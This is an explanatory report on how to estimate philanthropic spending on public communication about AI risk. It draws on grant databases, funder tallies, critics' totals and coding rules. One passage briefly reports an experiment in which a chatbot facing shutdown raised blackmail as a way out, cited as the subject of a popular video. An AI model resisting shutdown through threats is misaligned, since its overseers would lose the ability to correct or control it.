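# How much philanthropy spends on telling the public about AI risk, and how the total is estimated

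## What counts as philanthropic spending on AI risk communication

Foundations and wealthy individuals fund some of what the public hears about the dangers of advanced AI. They pay for YouTube explainers, documentaries, podcasts, advertising, newsroom fellowships and deals with popular video makers. The dangers range from AI that helps people build biological weapons to AI that escapes human control, which some researchers think could cause human extinction.

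Most of this public work is recent. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace a network of donors and nonprofits back to 2000. The network focused on technical research for most of its history, but a growing part of it turned to public activism after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By spring 2026, nonprofits were recruiting YouTube and TikTok creators directly. One nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had backed 30 projects through a "digital media accelerator", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

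Published tallies of AI safety funding don't list spending on public communication separately. Anyone estimating the total has to build it from grant records, tax returns and creators' own accounts, and the result depends heavily on what they count.

### Who wants the figure

Donors want cost figures so they can compare projects. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025) tries to estimate how many minutes of viewing each channel gets per dollar. In it, Austin Chen, co-founder of Manifund, a platform that channels donations to AI safety work, says that videos are among the platform's most popular projects and that he wanted better estimates of what they achieve. An error in a channel's cost can change its ranking and lead donors to fund the wrong channel.

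Critics want the figure because they suspect a coordinated campaign. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, blamed American distrust of AI on a $1 billion effort by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, connects the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the organisations in this field. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion is what a small circle of donors had given, over many years, to study or mitigate existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity). The largest of those donors was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Campos and Schiff put its AI risk grants at $330 million by 2023 and list uses such as training young researchers, conferences and academic research. Sacks called all of the money "propaganda money", but it includes research fellowships, which are not advertising.

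The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gives larger figures, saying that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's story on those figures deceptive, partly because the Post quoted the head of Build American AI without mentioning who funds it. Build American AI belongs to the network of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) with backers from the AI industry. Coefficient Giving's total giving is also a poor guide to its AI spending, because AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. It has described a $276 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as its largest ever.

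The suspicion still has some basis. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that people tied to the AI industry are pushing the "bought-and-paid-for" story, but concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public. He doesn't say how much funding these groups have.

Advocates want the figure because they think their side is badly outspent. An essay on the blog The Counterfactual calls for billions of dollars for mass media and says the field "hasn't really tried yet". Its main example is *The AI Doc*, a documentary that took $713,480 at the US box office, or roughly 64,000 tickets. Its evidence for the spending gap, though, comes from federal lobbying in 2025, when the AI industry spent $105 million and the Center for AI Safety's action fund spent $310,000. Lobbying is aimed at legislators, so those figures don't show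 which side spends more on reaching the public. Election funding has also shifted since then. By October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) was describing AI safety PACs as a major funding force, while Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the quarter.

A fair comparison needs matching figures from the companies, which could be either measured media or sales and marketing expense. Measured media is advertising that tracking firms can observe and price, such as television spots and online ads. Sales and marketing expense, a line in a company's accounts, is normally much larger because it covers sales staff, promotions and related costs as well as advertising.

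### Five test cases

AI risk communication means media and campaigns for the general public that are mainly about the dangers of advanced AI. This definition is a coding rule, a written rule for deciding which category a grant or cost belongs to. Without one, two people sorting the same grants will get different totals. Software can also mislabel grants. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels in Trace, its grant database, and that some may be wrong.

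Because the definition specifies "advanced AI", it includes a film about AI systems escaping control but excludes a campaign about biased hiring software. Campos and Schiff distinguish the extreme-risk network from the AI ethics community, which focuses on issues such as bias, discrimination and transparency, though they acknowledge that the two overlap.

The full cost of a video explaining AI risk counts. The channel AI in Context, run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent $50,750 on one such video plus about $75,200 of staff time, according to Abramovitch, so about $126,000 counts. When a funder sponsors part of a broader channel, only the sponsorship counts. For example, the nonprofit ControlAI sponsored one episode of Hank Green's science series SciShow, and the episode drew 1.8 million views. ControlAI's payment counts, but the rest of SciShow's budget does not. A creator fellowship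 in Berkeley required its fellows to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, but The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that this could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe, and one fellow's posts about AI are mainly about jobs. Counting the full cost of that programme would overstate spending on AI risk communication.

**An interview podcast that sometimes covers AI risk** doesn't count as a whole under the definition above, because AI risk isn't its main subject. Chen thought Dwarkesh Patel's podcast belonged in the YouTube study because it reaches important people, but an influential audience doesn't change what a show is mainly about. Abramovitch disagreed with Chen because he thought very few of the episodes were about AI safety. When he asked around 50 people about AI safety YouTubers, nobody mentioned Patel unprompted. Single episodes can still qualify, as would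 a grant to make them, but a general support grant, which the recipient may use for any of its work, would not.

**A journalism fellowship** is harder to classify. The Tarbell Fellowship places early and mid-career reporters in newsrooms for nine months; past hosts include The Guardian, Bloomberg and NBC News. Tarbell says in its call for applications that journalists can lead the public debate on AI and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving and FLI among the funders. Critics, including the Washington Examiner in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, say donors are buying coverage. But Tarbell also supports reporting on AI topics other than risk. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, lists six subjects for a recent round of reporting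 grants, including labour impacts and AI developments in China. A story about Chinese chip factories, for example, would not count as AI risk communication, so at most some fraction of the fellowship's cost belongs in a total.

A policy report written for officials and specialists does not count as public communication, but its press launch does, because press work and video clips are aimed at the public. The same distinction applies to research. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised blackmail as a way out. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the video flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after he put "murder" in the title. His video counts as AI risk communication, but the experiment was research, so its cost should not be added to the video's.

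A television advertisement that asks viewers to support a bill counts if its main subject is the dangers of AI. The nearest real example comes from the other side of the debate and is Build American AI's $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy. Influencers working for that group were to present China's technological rise as the threat, so their videos don't count. Most candidate advertisements don't count either. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, cites two that were paid for with AI money but aren't about AI. One praises a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and the other calls a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A super PAC's total spending is therefore a poor measure of how much the public heard about AI.

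### Whose money counts

Philanthropic money here means gifts from individuals, foundations and charitable funds, with no financial return to the giver. The videos and films that these gifts support also receive several other kinds of money.

The total excludes investments. Coefficient Giving also puts money into for-profit AI companies, and its standard practice is now to pass the resulting shares straight to the Against Malaria Foundation. That money is excluded because buying the shares is an investment, even though the profits go to charity.

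Sponsorship is easy to miscount because it can either reduce the amount donors need to cover or be philanthropic spending itself. *The Cognitive Revolution*, an AI podcast, cost about $750,000 over two years by Abramovitch's estimate, including a salary for the host's time, and brought in about $500,000 from sponsors and YouTube. Donors therefore covered at most $250,000, and perhaps nothing, since he also says the show makes money. In ControlAI's deal with SciShow, the sponsor was a nonprofit. The creator books the payment as ordinary advertising income, but it belongs in the philanthropic total to the extent that donors fund ControlAI.

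Money that audiences spend on books and cinema tickets does not count as philanthropic spending. This excludes sales of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligent AI, but a grant to promote the book would count.

Company donations are also excluded, even when the recipient is a safety group. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, an advocacy group that plans to back candidates from both parties. It has also committed $200 million with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, and The Next Web points out that both sums come from the company rather than from individual shareholders. A founder's personal gift would count as philanthropy. The distinction is small, since either way the wealth comes from the same few companies, but if the total included company donations, comparing it with AI companies' marketing would put those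 companies' money on both sides. The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify because it is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. This doesn't affect the 2025 total, because Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) credits the foundation with no AI safety grants that year.

### One grant, three figures for 2025

Suppose a foundation signs a $3 million grant in 2025 to pay for three years of videos. It sends $1 million on signing and will send another $1 million in each of 2026 and 2027. The recipient hires staff over the summer and spends $400,000 by the end of December.

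The funder has promised $3 million (the commitment) and paid out $1 million in the year (the disbursement), and the recipient has spent $400,000 in the year (the expenditure). All three are correct figures for 2025, though the largest is seven and a half times the smallest. Expenditure is closest to what reached the public, but funders tend to publicise commitments.

Grant records are only sometimes clear about which figure they give. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* entry clearly lists the year (2025), term (12 months), amount ($300,000) and purpose. A reader can spread that money over time and see that it paid for dialogues among scientists, which aren't public communication. Headlines are less clear, and Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) combines $8 million for named organisations with $10 million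 for an open call that hadn't yet taken place. The fund's subject is AI's effect on society in general, so most of the money would probably fall outside the definition anyway.

Some figures are for money that has been recommended or planned but not yet committed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, published $34.33 million of recommendations in 2025. Donors usually follow them, but Manifund records that the fund withdrew one in October 2026 after part of the money had been paid. FLI's accelerator says on an application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. That would be $1.2 million if sustained for a year, but a plan is weaker evidence of spending than a payment.

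### Narrow, apportioned and whole-organisation counts

Most of the difficulty comes from organisations that do several kinds of work. Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million in 2025 on research, policy work and outreach. That includes $500,000 that donors gave specifically for a video series, and about a fifth of the whole budget goes to public communication.

The narrow count includes only money given or spent expressly for AI risk communication, which here is the $500,000 for the video series. The apportioned count also includes an estimated outreach share, the fraction of an organisation's spending that goes to public communication. Here that share is a fifth of $10 million. The resulting $2 million already includes the video series, so the apportioned count is $1.5 million higher than the narrow one. The whole-organisation count includes the entire budget of every organisation that does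 any AI risk communication, which here is $10 million.

The narrow count misses spending such as the salary of a press officer paid from a general support grant. The apportioned count depends on a fraction that outsiders usually have to guess. The whole-organisation count can include almost any spending. The Argument, a center-left news outlet, received $1 million from Open Philanthropy for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth", and the Washington Examiner objects that it then ran a positive review of a book about AI destroying humanity. If that review counts as AI risk communication, the whole-organisation count includes the outlet's entire budget. Sacks's $1 billion is closest to a whole-organisation count, with many years added together.

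The raw numbers come from grant databases, annual reports and tax returns. Grant databases list individual awards, usually with the recipient, date, amount and a short purpose, but the same dollar can appear in two lists when one funder passes on another's money (regranting). In annual reports, any split between research and outreach follows categories that the organisation chose. Tax returns (Form 990 for most US nonprofits, Form 990-PF for private foundations) cover a full financial year in a standard format, but they usually become public many months after the year ends.

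## Tallies of all AI safety funding, and why they give no figure for communication

Stephen McAleese updated his tally of AI safety funding in January 2025 and put the total for 2024 at $111.2 million. He used code to add up grants in the public databases of Open Philanthropy and other funds, then estimated the rest. Open Philanthropy accounts for $63.6 million of the total and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $13.2 million. A research programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, adds $10 million, and a round of research grants from OpenAI adds $9.9 million. The other $14.5 million comes from FLI, the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes small grants to individuals and new projects), a safety fund set up by AI companies, Manifund, and a catch-all category.

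That table has one line for each funder. If a foundation pays for a YouTube video and a mathematics paper, both go into the same line, so the table can't show what donors spent on communication.

McAleese set out to count funding for research on risks from advanced AI, and one commenter complained that this leaves out activism and public outreach. The total probably includes some outreach anyway. One of McAleese's examples for 2023 is a $4 million general support grant from Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety. That year the center organised an open letter ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk, and launched it in the New York Times, as Nirit Weiss-Blatt recounts in Techdirt's *2023*. Some of the $4 million may have paid for work on the letter, but the grant record doesn't show whether it did.

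The total also depends on judgement calls. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $19.86 million in 2024, and McAleese classed about two thirds of it as AI safety. He removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice. He counted each multi-year grant in a single year, so an $11 million, five-year award to a Berkeley research centre falls entirely in 2021. His figures are therefore closer to the amounts committed each year than to the amounts paid out.

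His weakest number is probably the $5 million for FLI, which he guessed from its announced grant programmes. Another reader, using much the same list of funders, projected $30 million for FLI and $189 million for the field. That reader assumed that FLI could turn half of a roughly $600 million cryptocurrency gift into cash and spend it over ten years, but doubted in the same comment that it would spend nearly that much in 2024.

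About $20 million of the $111.2 million comes from the NSF and OpenAI, so it isn't philanthropy as defined above. This division is inexact, because Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the NSF programme planned to spend over two years.

### What Trace adds

Manifund launched Trace in August 2026 to put records from many funders into one searchable database. Several similar lists existed already, but none was as complete as its makers wanted. At launch, Trace listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003, in over 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients, according to *Announcing Trace* (2026).

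By 1 November 2026, Manifund listed totals of $3.5 billion, more than 4,900 grants and more than 800 funders. The roughly 400 grants added since launch account for $700 million, or about $1.75 million each, compared with an average of about $620,000 at launch. Donors didn't necessarily give all that money after launch, because the Trace database also grows when Manifund finds older grants. Since the totals change, a quoted figure needs a date.

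In late August 2026 Manifund listed 25 sources for Trace, two of which it had planned but not yet added. Most are funders' own grant lists, including those of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. Others are tax returns, recipients' disclosures, and the records of individual donors. Several of these need care:

- The archived website of the FTX Future Fund lists grants from a fund that collapsed in November 2022. McAleese left out anything after 1 August that year because many later recipients had to return the money.
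- The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, so its grants don't belong in a philanthropic total.
- FLI appears twice, through its grant list and its tax returns, and so does Jaan Tallinn, through his own donation records and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Duplicates have to come out before anyone adds up the rows.
- Vipul Naik, whose older donations database supplied some of the data, asked Manifund to warn users that his records are preliminary.

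Trace also contains many animal welfare grants, which came with the data from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds. To separate them from AI safety grants, users have to rely on cause labels, most of which AI assigned. Even if every label were correct, they wouldn't isolate communication, because they record only which problem a grant addresses. A documentary about AI escaping human control and a laboratory study of the same danger would get the same cause label. Telling them apart requires a second label for the kind of work each grant funded.

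Some funders don't publish their grants. For each of these, Manifund enters a single estimate for the whole fund, marked as an estimate, because it considers a guess more helpful than nothing. That is reasonable for measuring the size of the field, but useless for finding communication grants, since the estimate doesn't list recipients or describe individual grants.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund shows how much spending can go unitemised this way. JueYan Zhang founded it in 2023 to fill urgent funding gaps with several donors' money. The fund says it has made more than 150 grants, but Trace has only 49 records for it. These are worth about $47 million, and Trace itemises only 9% of that sum, leaving about $43 million with no recipient listed.

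Manifund estimates the fund's 2025 giving at $15 million. The fund's account on Manifund's platform, one of several channels it uses, shows 17 grants worth $1.75 million. If those are the only itemised grants for the year, a search for communication spending would cover $1.75 million and miss the other $13.25 million, which might or might not include a large advertising campaign.

### The pool for 2025

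The Funder Bulletin, a digest that Manifund updates regularly, gives a total for each of the main AI safety funders. For a single year, it is a better starting point than Trace because its notes explain where most of the figures come from.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | no figure | $200M |
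| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | no figure | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | no figure | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | 20 | $4M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M |
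| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | treated as 0 | $11M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | no figure | $100M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | no figure | about $10M |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row, but it doesn't expect this to change the overall picture much. Coefficient Giving supplies 72% of the 2025 total, so any breakdown of that total depends more on how it describes its grants than on all the other funders' records.

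These sums are much larger than McAleese's $111.2 million for 2024, partly because the tallies include different things. Coefficient's $409 million, for instance, combines its AI fund with an $85 million fund for global catastrophic risks. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so its $60 million is largely money that others gave on its recommendation.

The 2026 column is much less reliable. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down. About $416 million of the expected total comes from funders with zero or no figure for 2025, so dividing the 2026 total by the 2025 total would overstate how fast existing donors are increasing their giving.

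The table also omits some funding. It gives no 2025 figure for Astralis, which says it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. It does not include FLI, whose digital media accelerator pays for public communication about AI risk, or gifts that individuals make directly to a film-maker or campaign.

So $566 million is a rough measure of the organised funding from which communication grants could come. Communication spending would be about $11 million if it were 2% of that total, and about $57 million if it were 10%. The tallies don't show which share is closer to the truth, so estimating it requires sorting the grants themselves.

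### Sorting the grants

The quickest method is a keyword search, which takes minutes because Trace lets users download all its grants. The hard part is choosing the keywords, as a few real grant descriptions show.

A search for "communication", "media", "outreach", "video" and "podcast" would find the $288,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the AI Safety Communications Centre. This result is relevant because the centre connects journalists with AI safety experts, though it also gives communications support to the AI safety community itself.

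The search would miss a $12,600 grant from 2024 for "Testing and spreading messages to reduce AI x-risk", listed in Longterm Wiki's *Child of Manifund* (2026). Searching for "messag" would find it, but would also find $500,000 that FLI gave the Center for Humane Technology for AI policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) cites that grant as evidence that the center isn't neutral. Getting a community to agree on its messages may help later campaigns, but neither that nor policy work is media for the general public. The new search term would therefore add a doubtful grant about 40 times as large as the correct one.

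Adding "public" to the five original search terms causes a similar problem, because it finds relevant projects but also donations that shouldn't be counted in full. Holly Elmore, an activist, asked donors on Manifund to help her organise activities that would "increase public pressure" for a moratorium on frontier AI. A public campaign of this kind fits the definition if its main subject is the danger of AI, but her description contains none of the original terms. If the search covers donors' comments too, "public" also finds a $50,000 donation to Lightcone on Manifund, because the donor hoped for "better public discussion" of AI safety ideas. Counting all $50,000 as public communication would be wrong, because Lightcone's main projects are an event venue, a specialist discussion forum and websites for causes it supports.

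No list of keywords can classify a grant whose title doesn't show how the money was used. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $1,610,178 to an organisation called SeedAI under the title "General Support". A keyword search would record that as zero communication spending, when the correct entry is "unknown".

Reading every grant by hand is slower but handles these cases better. The five funders for which the bulletin gives grant counts made 511 grants in 2025, worth about $461 million, or roughly four fifths of the money in the table. At five minutes each, one person could read all the descriptions in about 43 hours. Looking up what each recipient does would take longer, but still only a few weeks.

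*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) set a precedent by dividing spending by field of work, using grant abstracts for FLI's grantees and websites for other projects. For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, the paper estimated the relevant proportion from their mix of projects. It also tried to count money when recipients did the work rather than when funders announced the grant, which is close to how expenditure should be counted.

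The whole field amounted to only $6.6 million in 2016. Outreach projects were small, and the article suggests that organisations were holding back for fear of framing the issue badly. It also says that research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did significant outreach, and that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* arguably counts as outreach too. Counting only the projects labelled "outreach" would have missed both, and the same method would miss much more money now.

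Hand coding also doesn't work for grants that have no published description. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 327 Long-Term Future Fund grants totalling $12.16 million. Of the recipients, 52 asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which were worth $1.41 million, or about 12% of the money paid out.

A language model could do the first reading. Given the coding rule and a grant description, it would choose "yes", "partly", "no" or "unknown" and quote the words that support its choice. The quotation matters because a model may fill in a missing purpose using information about the recipient from its training data. For example, it could code a "General Support" grant to a group known for its videos as a video grant.

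A person would still have to check both the grants the model marked as communication and the ones it rejected. If the model marks 40 of the 511 grants and the checker agrees with 30 of them, its precision, the share of marked grants that are correct, is 75%. If the checker then finds two communication grants in a random sample of 100 from the 471 rejected, that would suggest the model missed about nine in all. It would have found roughly 30 of 39 communication grants, a recall of 77%.

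Those percentages are based on the number of grants, but the total is in dollars. Missing nine grants of $12,600 would barely change the estimate, while missing one of $5 million could make it far too low. It would make more sense to read every grant above, say, $500,000 by hand and use the model and the random check for the rest.

### Why critics' totals are larger

Weiss-Blatt's estimates start from much the same public records. In her Techdirt article at the end of 2023, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with charitable money. She drew on funders' websites and two donation databases, and named Open Philanthropy as the main source, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term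 Future Fund. She may well have used McAleese's tally, because her description of what the figure leaves out, such as work on fairness, privacy and disinformation, matches his almost word for word.

In a post on X, copied in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt says that two summaries of the public data, one totaling $500 million and the other $883 million, left out $665 million belonging to FLI. By adding it, she gets totals of about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

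That $665 million was a single cryptocurrency gift in 2021, and it makes up 57% of the lower total. McAleese knew about the gift and left it off his chart. His choice makes more sense for measuring activity, because FLI received the money in one year and can spend it over many. FLI's published grants for 2025 come to $7.08 million, not counting what it spends on its own work. Weiss-Blatt's choice to include the gift is defensible for measuring how much money the movement has available, but the resulting total is a poor guide to how much anyone has spent, especially on publicity.

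In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt argues that three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, are behind the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She also argues that reporters should tell readers who funds the people they quote, which would be useful whatever the total is. But her totals include research grants and scholarships, so a large sum doesn't necessarily mean much was spent on publicity.

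A group can also get publicity with little money. Weiss-Blatt describes Stop AI, a protest group whose slogans include "AI Will Kill Us All", as a volunteer effort without the funding that much of the movement has, so it would barely affect a funding total. It had four full-time members and about 15 part-time helpers in the San Francisco Bay Area, yet the national technology press covered it.

The largest numbers come from critics who count money that nobody has given yet. Pirate Wires (2026) estimates that well over $100 billion in philanthropic money could become available when OpenAI and Anthropic go public. This money is equity pledged to philanthropic causes. Its value depends on future share prices, and it isn't reserved for AI safety, let alone for advertising.

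Roytburg reports that Sacks claimed the $1 billion had turned Americans against AI, and cited as evidence polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to show the effect of donors' money.

Open Philanthropy replied to Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and that much of its giving goes to scientific and technological progress. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog on effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics claim. Weiss-Blatt's own map of it includes university laboratories and blogs that use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. Adelstein also argued that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which aren't the dangers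 these donors emphasise. In their replies, neither Open Philanthropy nor Adelstein disputed the $1 billion or estimated how much of it paid for publicity.

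## Coefficient Giving's grant database

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the 2025 money in Manifund's table, so a search for communication grants has to start with Coefficient Giving's records. It publishes a separate grant list for each fund, and two funds cover most of its AI work. When Manifund checked the lists in October 2026, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund had 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025, and the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund had 43 worth $85.0 million.

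According to Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, the AI fund supports technical safety research, policy work, "capacity building" and new projects that would matter most if very powerful AI arrives soon. The GCR Opportunities Fund pays for work on catastrophic risks that doesn't fit the AI or biosecurity funds. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* mentions academic research, career support and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement, so some of the $85.0 million may have little to do with AI. Neither fund has a heading for media.

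### What a grant record shows

One grant with an unusually clear purpose went to Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, in February 2024. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* lists the amount as $1,495,355 and the purpose as animating videos about "AI and AI risk" and other topics, such as rationality and effective altruism. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donors, and it publishes its own copies of grant records.

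Coefficient's own list, from when it was still called Open Philanthropy, had slightly different fields: title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. Titles ranged from the very specific ("Video Animation Costs") to "General Support". Like Trace's cause labels, the focus area didn't identify the kind of work funded. The amount was the sum committed.

The organisation field is less helpful for grants to individuals. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that the funder stopped naming most individual recipients in 2023, though it still gives the amount and focus area. If it paid someone working alone to make YouTube videos, a reader might not be able to find the channel.

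Most grants also had a page with a short summary, which Coefficient Giving produced from 2012 until mid-2025, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Losing these pages matters because the summaries often gave a grant's length, which the old list didn't include.

The descriptions also helped when titles were vague. For example, Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* describes a $28.7 million, three-year grant dated September 2025. The grant was for expanding a technical research team, with an internship and fellowship programme, and for a governance team. None of that is public communication, though "field-building" in the title could have included it.

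### Media grants within "capacity building"

Coefficient Giving invites media proposals through *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, an open call that replaced a 2021 programme for outreach projects. Its "resources, media, and communications" category includes books, newsletters, documentaries, YouTube videos and podcasts. The call also has categories for training, events and groups, and accepts proposals for career advice, co-working spaces and discussion platforms.

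The published focus area doesn't distinguish between these categories. A $165,000 grant for a summer programme at Stanford and a $2.7 million marketing grant to 80,000 Hours both had the label "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

Even a label for media wouldn't show exactly how much is spent on reaching the general public. The call's hypothetical examples include a publication that summarises and comments on new alignment research, and most of its readers would probably already follow the field. Coefficient says capacity building aims to get more people into careers on these problems, support those already in such careers and share knowledge. A podcast that persuades a few hundred engineers to change jobs could serve that aim without reaching the general public.

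Some communication grants are also classified outside capacity building. Open Philanthropy put its $288,000 grant for the AI Safety Communications Centre under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Coefficient asks applicants to apply to another team's funding call if their project fits it, and may redirect applications, so a media project about AI legislation could end up with the governance team. In a December 2025 newsletter, Coefficient Giving advertised for a programme officer to help build the "strategic communications capacity" of the AI governance field. The governance side may therefore make more communication grants in 2026, but the advertisement is little evidence of what it funded in 2025.

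Media grants may be easy to overlook because capacity-building grants tend to be small. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* gives an average of around $300,000 for capacity-building grants, compared with about $1.8 million across the 232 grants on the two funds' 2025 lists. Reading only the grants above $500,000 by hand would miss the typical capacity-building grant.

### Grants from 2025 that may include communication

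The table lists four grants to organisations that do, or might do, some outreach. The list is partial, so other grants could add to any of the three groups.

| Group | Recipient | Amount | Length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express media or marketing | 80,000 Hours | $2,700,000 | not stated | Marketing |
| General support | BlueDot Impact | $25,649,888 | three years | General support |
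| Unclear | FAR.AI | $6,650,000 | two years | Events, outreach and other programmes to build the AI safety field |
| Unclear | Global Shield | $2,320,000 | not stated | Advocacy on global catastrophic risks |

Express grants total $2.7 million, general support $25.6 million and unclear cases $9.0 million. The sum is $37.3 million, or about 9% of the money on the two 2025 lists. The share that went to AI risk communication is probably much smaller, because BlueDot's grant makes up nearly 70% of the $37.3 million.

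The 80,000 Hours grant is the only one of the four expressly for reaching an audience, but Open Philanthropy's list doesn't specify what the charity would market. The narrow count would include advertising for a video about AI risk from its AI in Context channel but not for its career advice, so the grant adds between $0 and $2.7 million to that count.

Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists BlueDot's grant under June 2025. BlueDot trains people in AI safety, mainly through online courses, which aren't media for the general public. It may well spend something on publicity, but working out how much requires its spending data.

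FAR.AI's grant is harder to classify. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* describes it as support for FAR.Futures, an initiative to help build and coordinate the fields of AI safety research and governance. The initiative includes "outreach activities", but these could easily be aimed at researchers and officials. I expect most of the $6.65 million to fall outside the definition.

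Global Shield's advocacy could also be aimed at governments, and global catastrophic risks include pandemics as well as AI. The grant's date is less certain than those of the other grants, but it appears near grants with 2025 in their titles, which suggests it is from the same year. Open Philanthropy listed it on both its biosecurity page and its AI page, so anyone adding up the two pages would count the $2.32 million twice.

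Coefficient also funds the Tarbell Center, but the table leaves this funding out because there is no dated amount. The missing amount could matter, since Tarbell offers stipends of up to $70,000 per fellow and planned to distribute $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025, according to its fundraising page for that year. Any Coefficient grant to Tarbell would go in the unclear group unless it was specifically for stories about AI risk.

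### Grants missing from the lists

Coefficient says its databases include the "vast majority" of its grants. It withholds some because publication could put grantees' safety or privacy at risk, or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal environments. The older Open Philanthropy policy gave the example of grantees who work on contentious political issues, whose opponents could use the information to prepare against them. Coefficient Giving's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says only that "many grants" are public, though that could just be cautious legal wording.

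Three large grants were missing from the public database when Manifund updated its bulletin on 1 November 2026: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Coefficient Giving publicly disclosed all three in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

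The entries for the three grants may be late. Coefficient usually publishes entries within a few months, and sometimes waits for a grantee's announcement. In its guidance, it also tells grantees that it prefers them to wait until a grant is paid before discussing it publicly, which suggests that grants become public only after payment. None of the three would change the 2025 communication figure, since they are recent and pay for research.

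For 2025, the evidence of missing grants is weaker. Coefficient says it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Manifund points out that this is more than the $324.3 million on the AI fund's list, even though that fund also covers policy. The gap is $26.7 million. But the GCR Opportunities Fund also pays for field-building, so some of the $351 million could be on its list, and there might be no gap.

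If the $26.7 million really is missing and contains the same proportion of express grants as the identified part of the lists, about 0.7%, it would add less than $0.2 million to the express total. That estimate is probably too low, because a funder might prefer not to publicise contentious work such as a campaign to restrict AI. A single unlisted campaign grant of $3 million would more than double the express total.

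### Totals that change after the year ends

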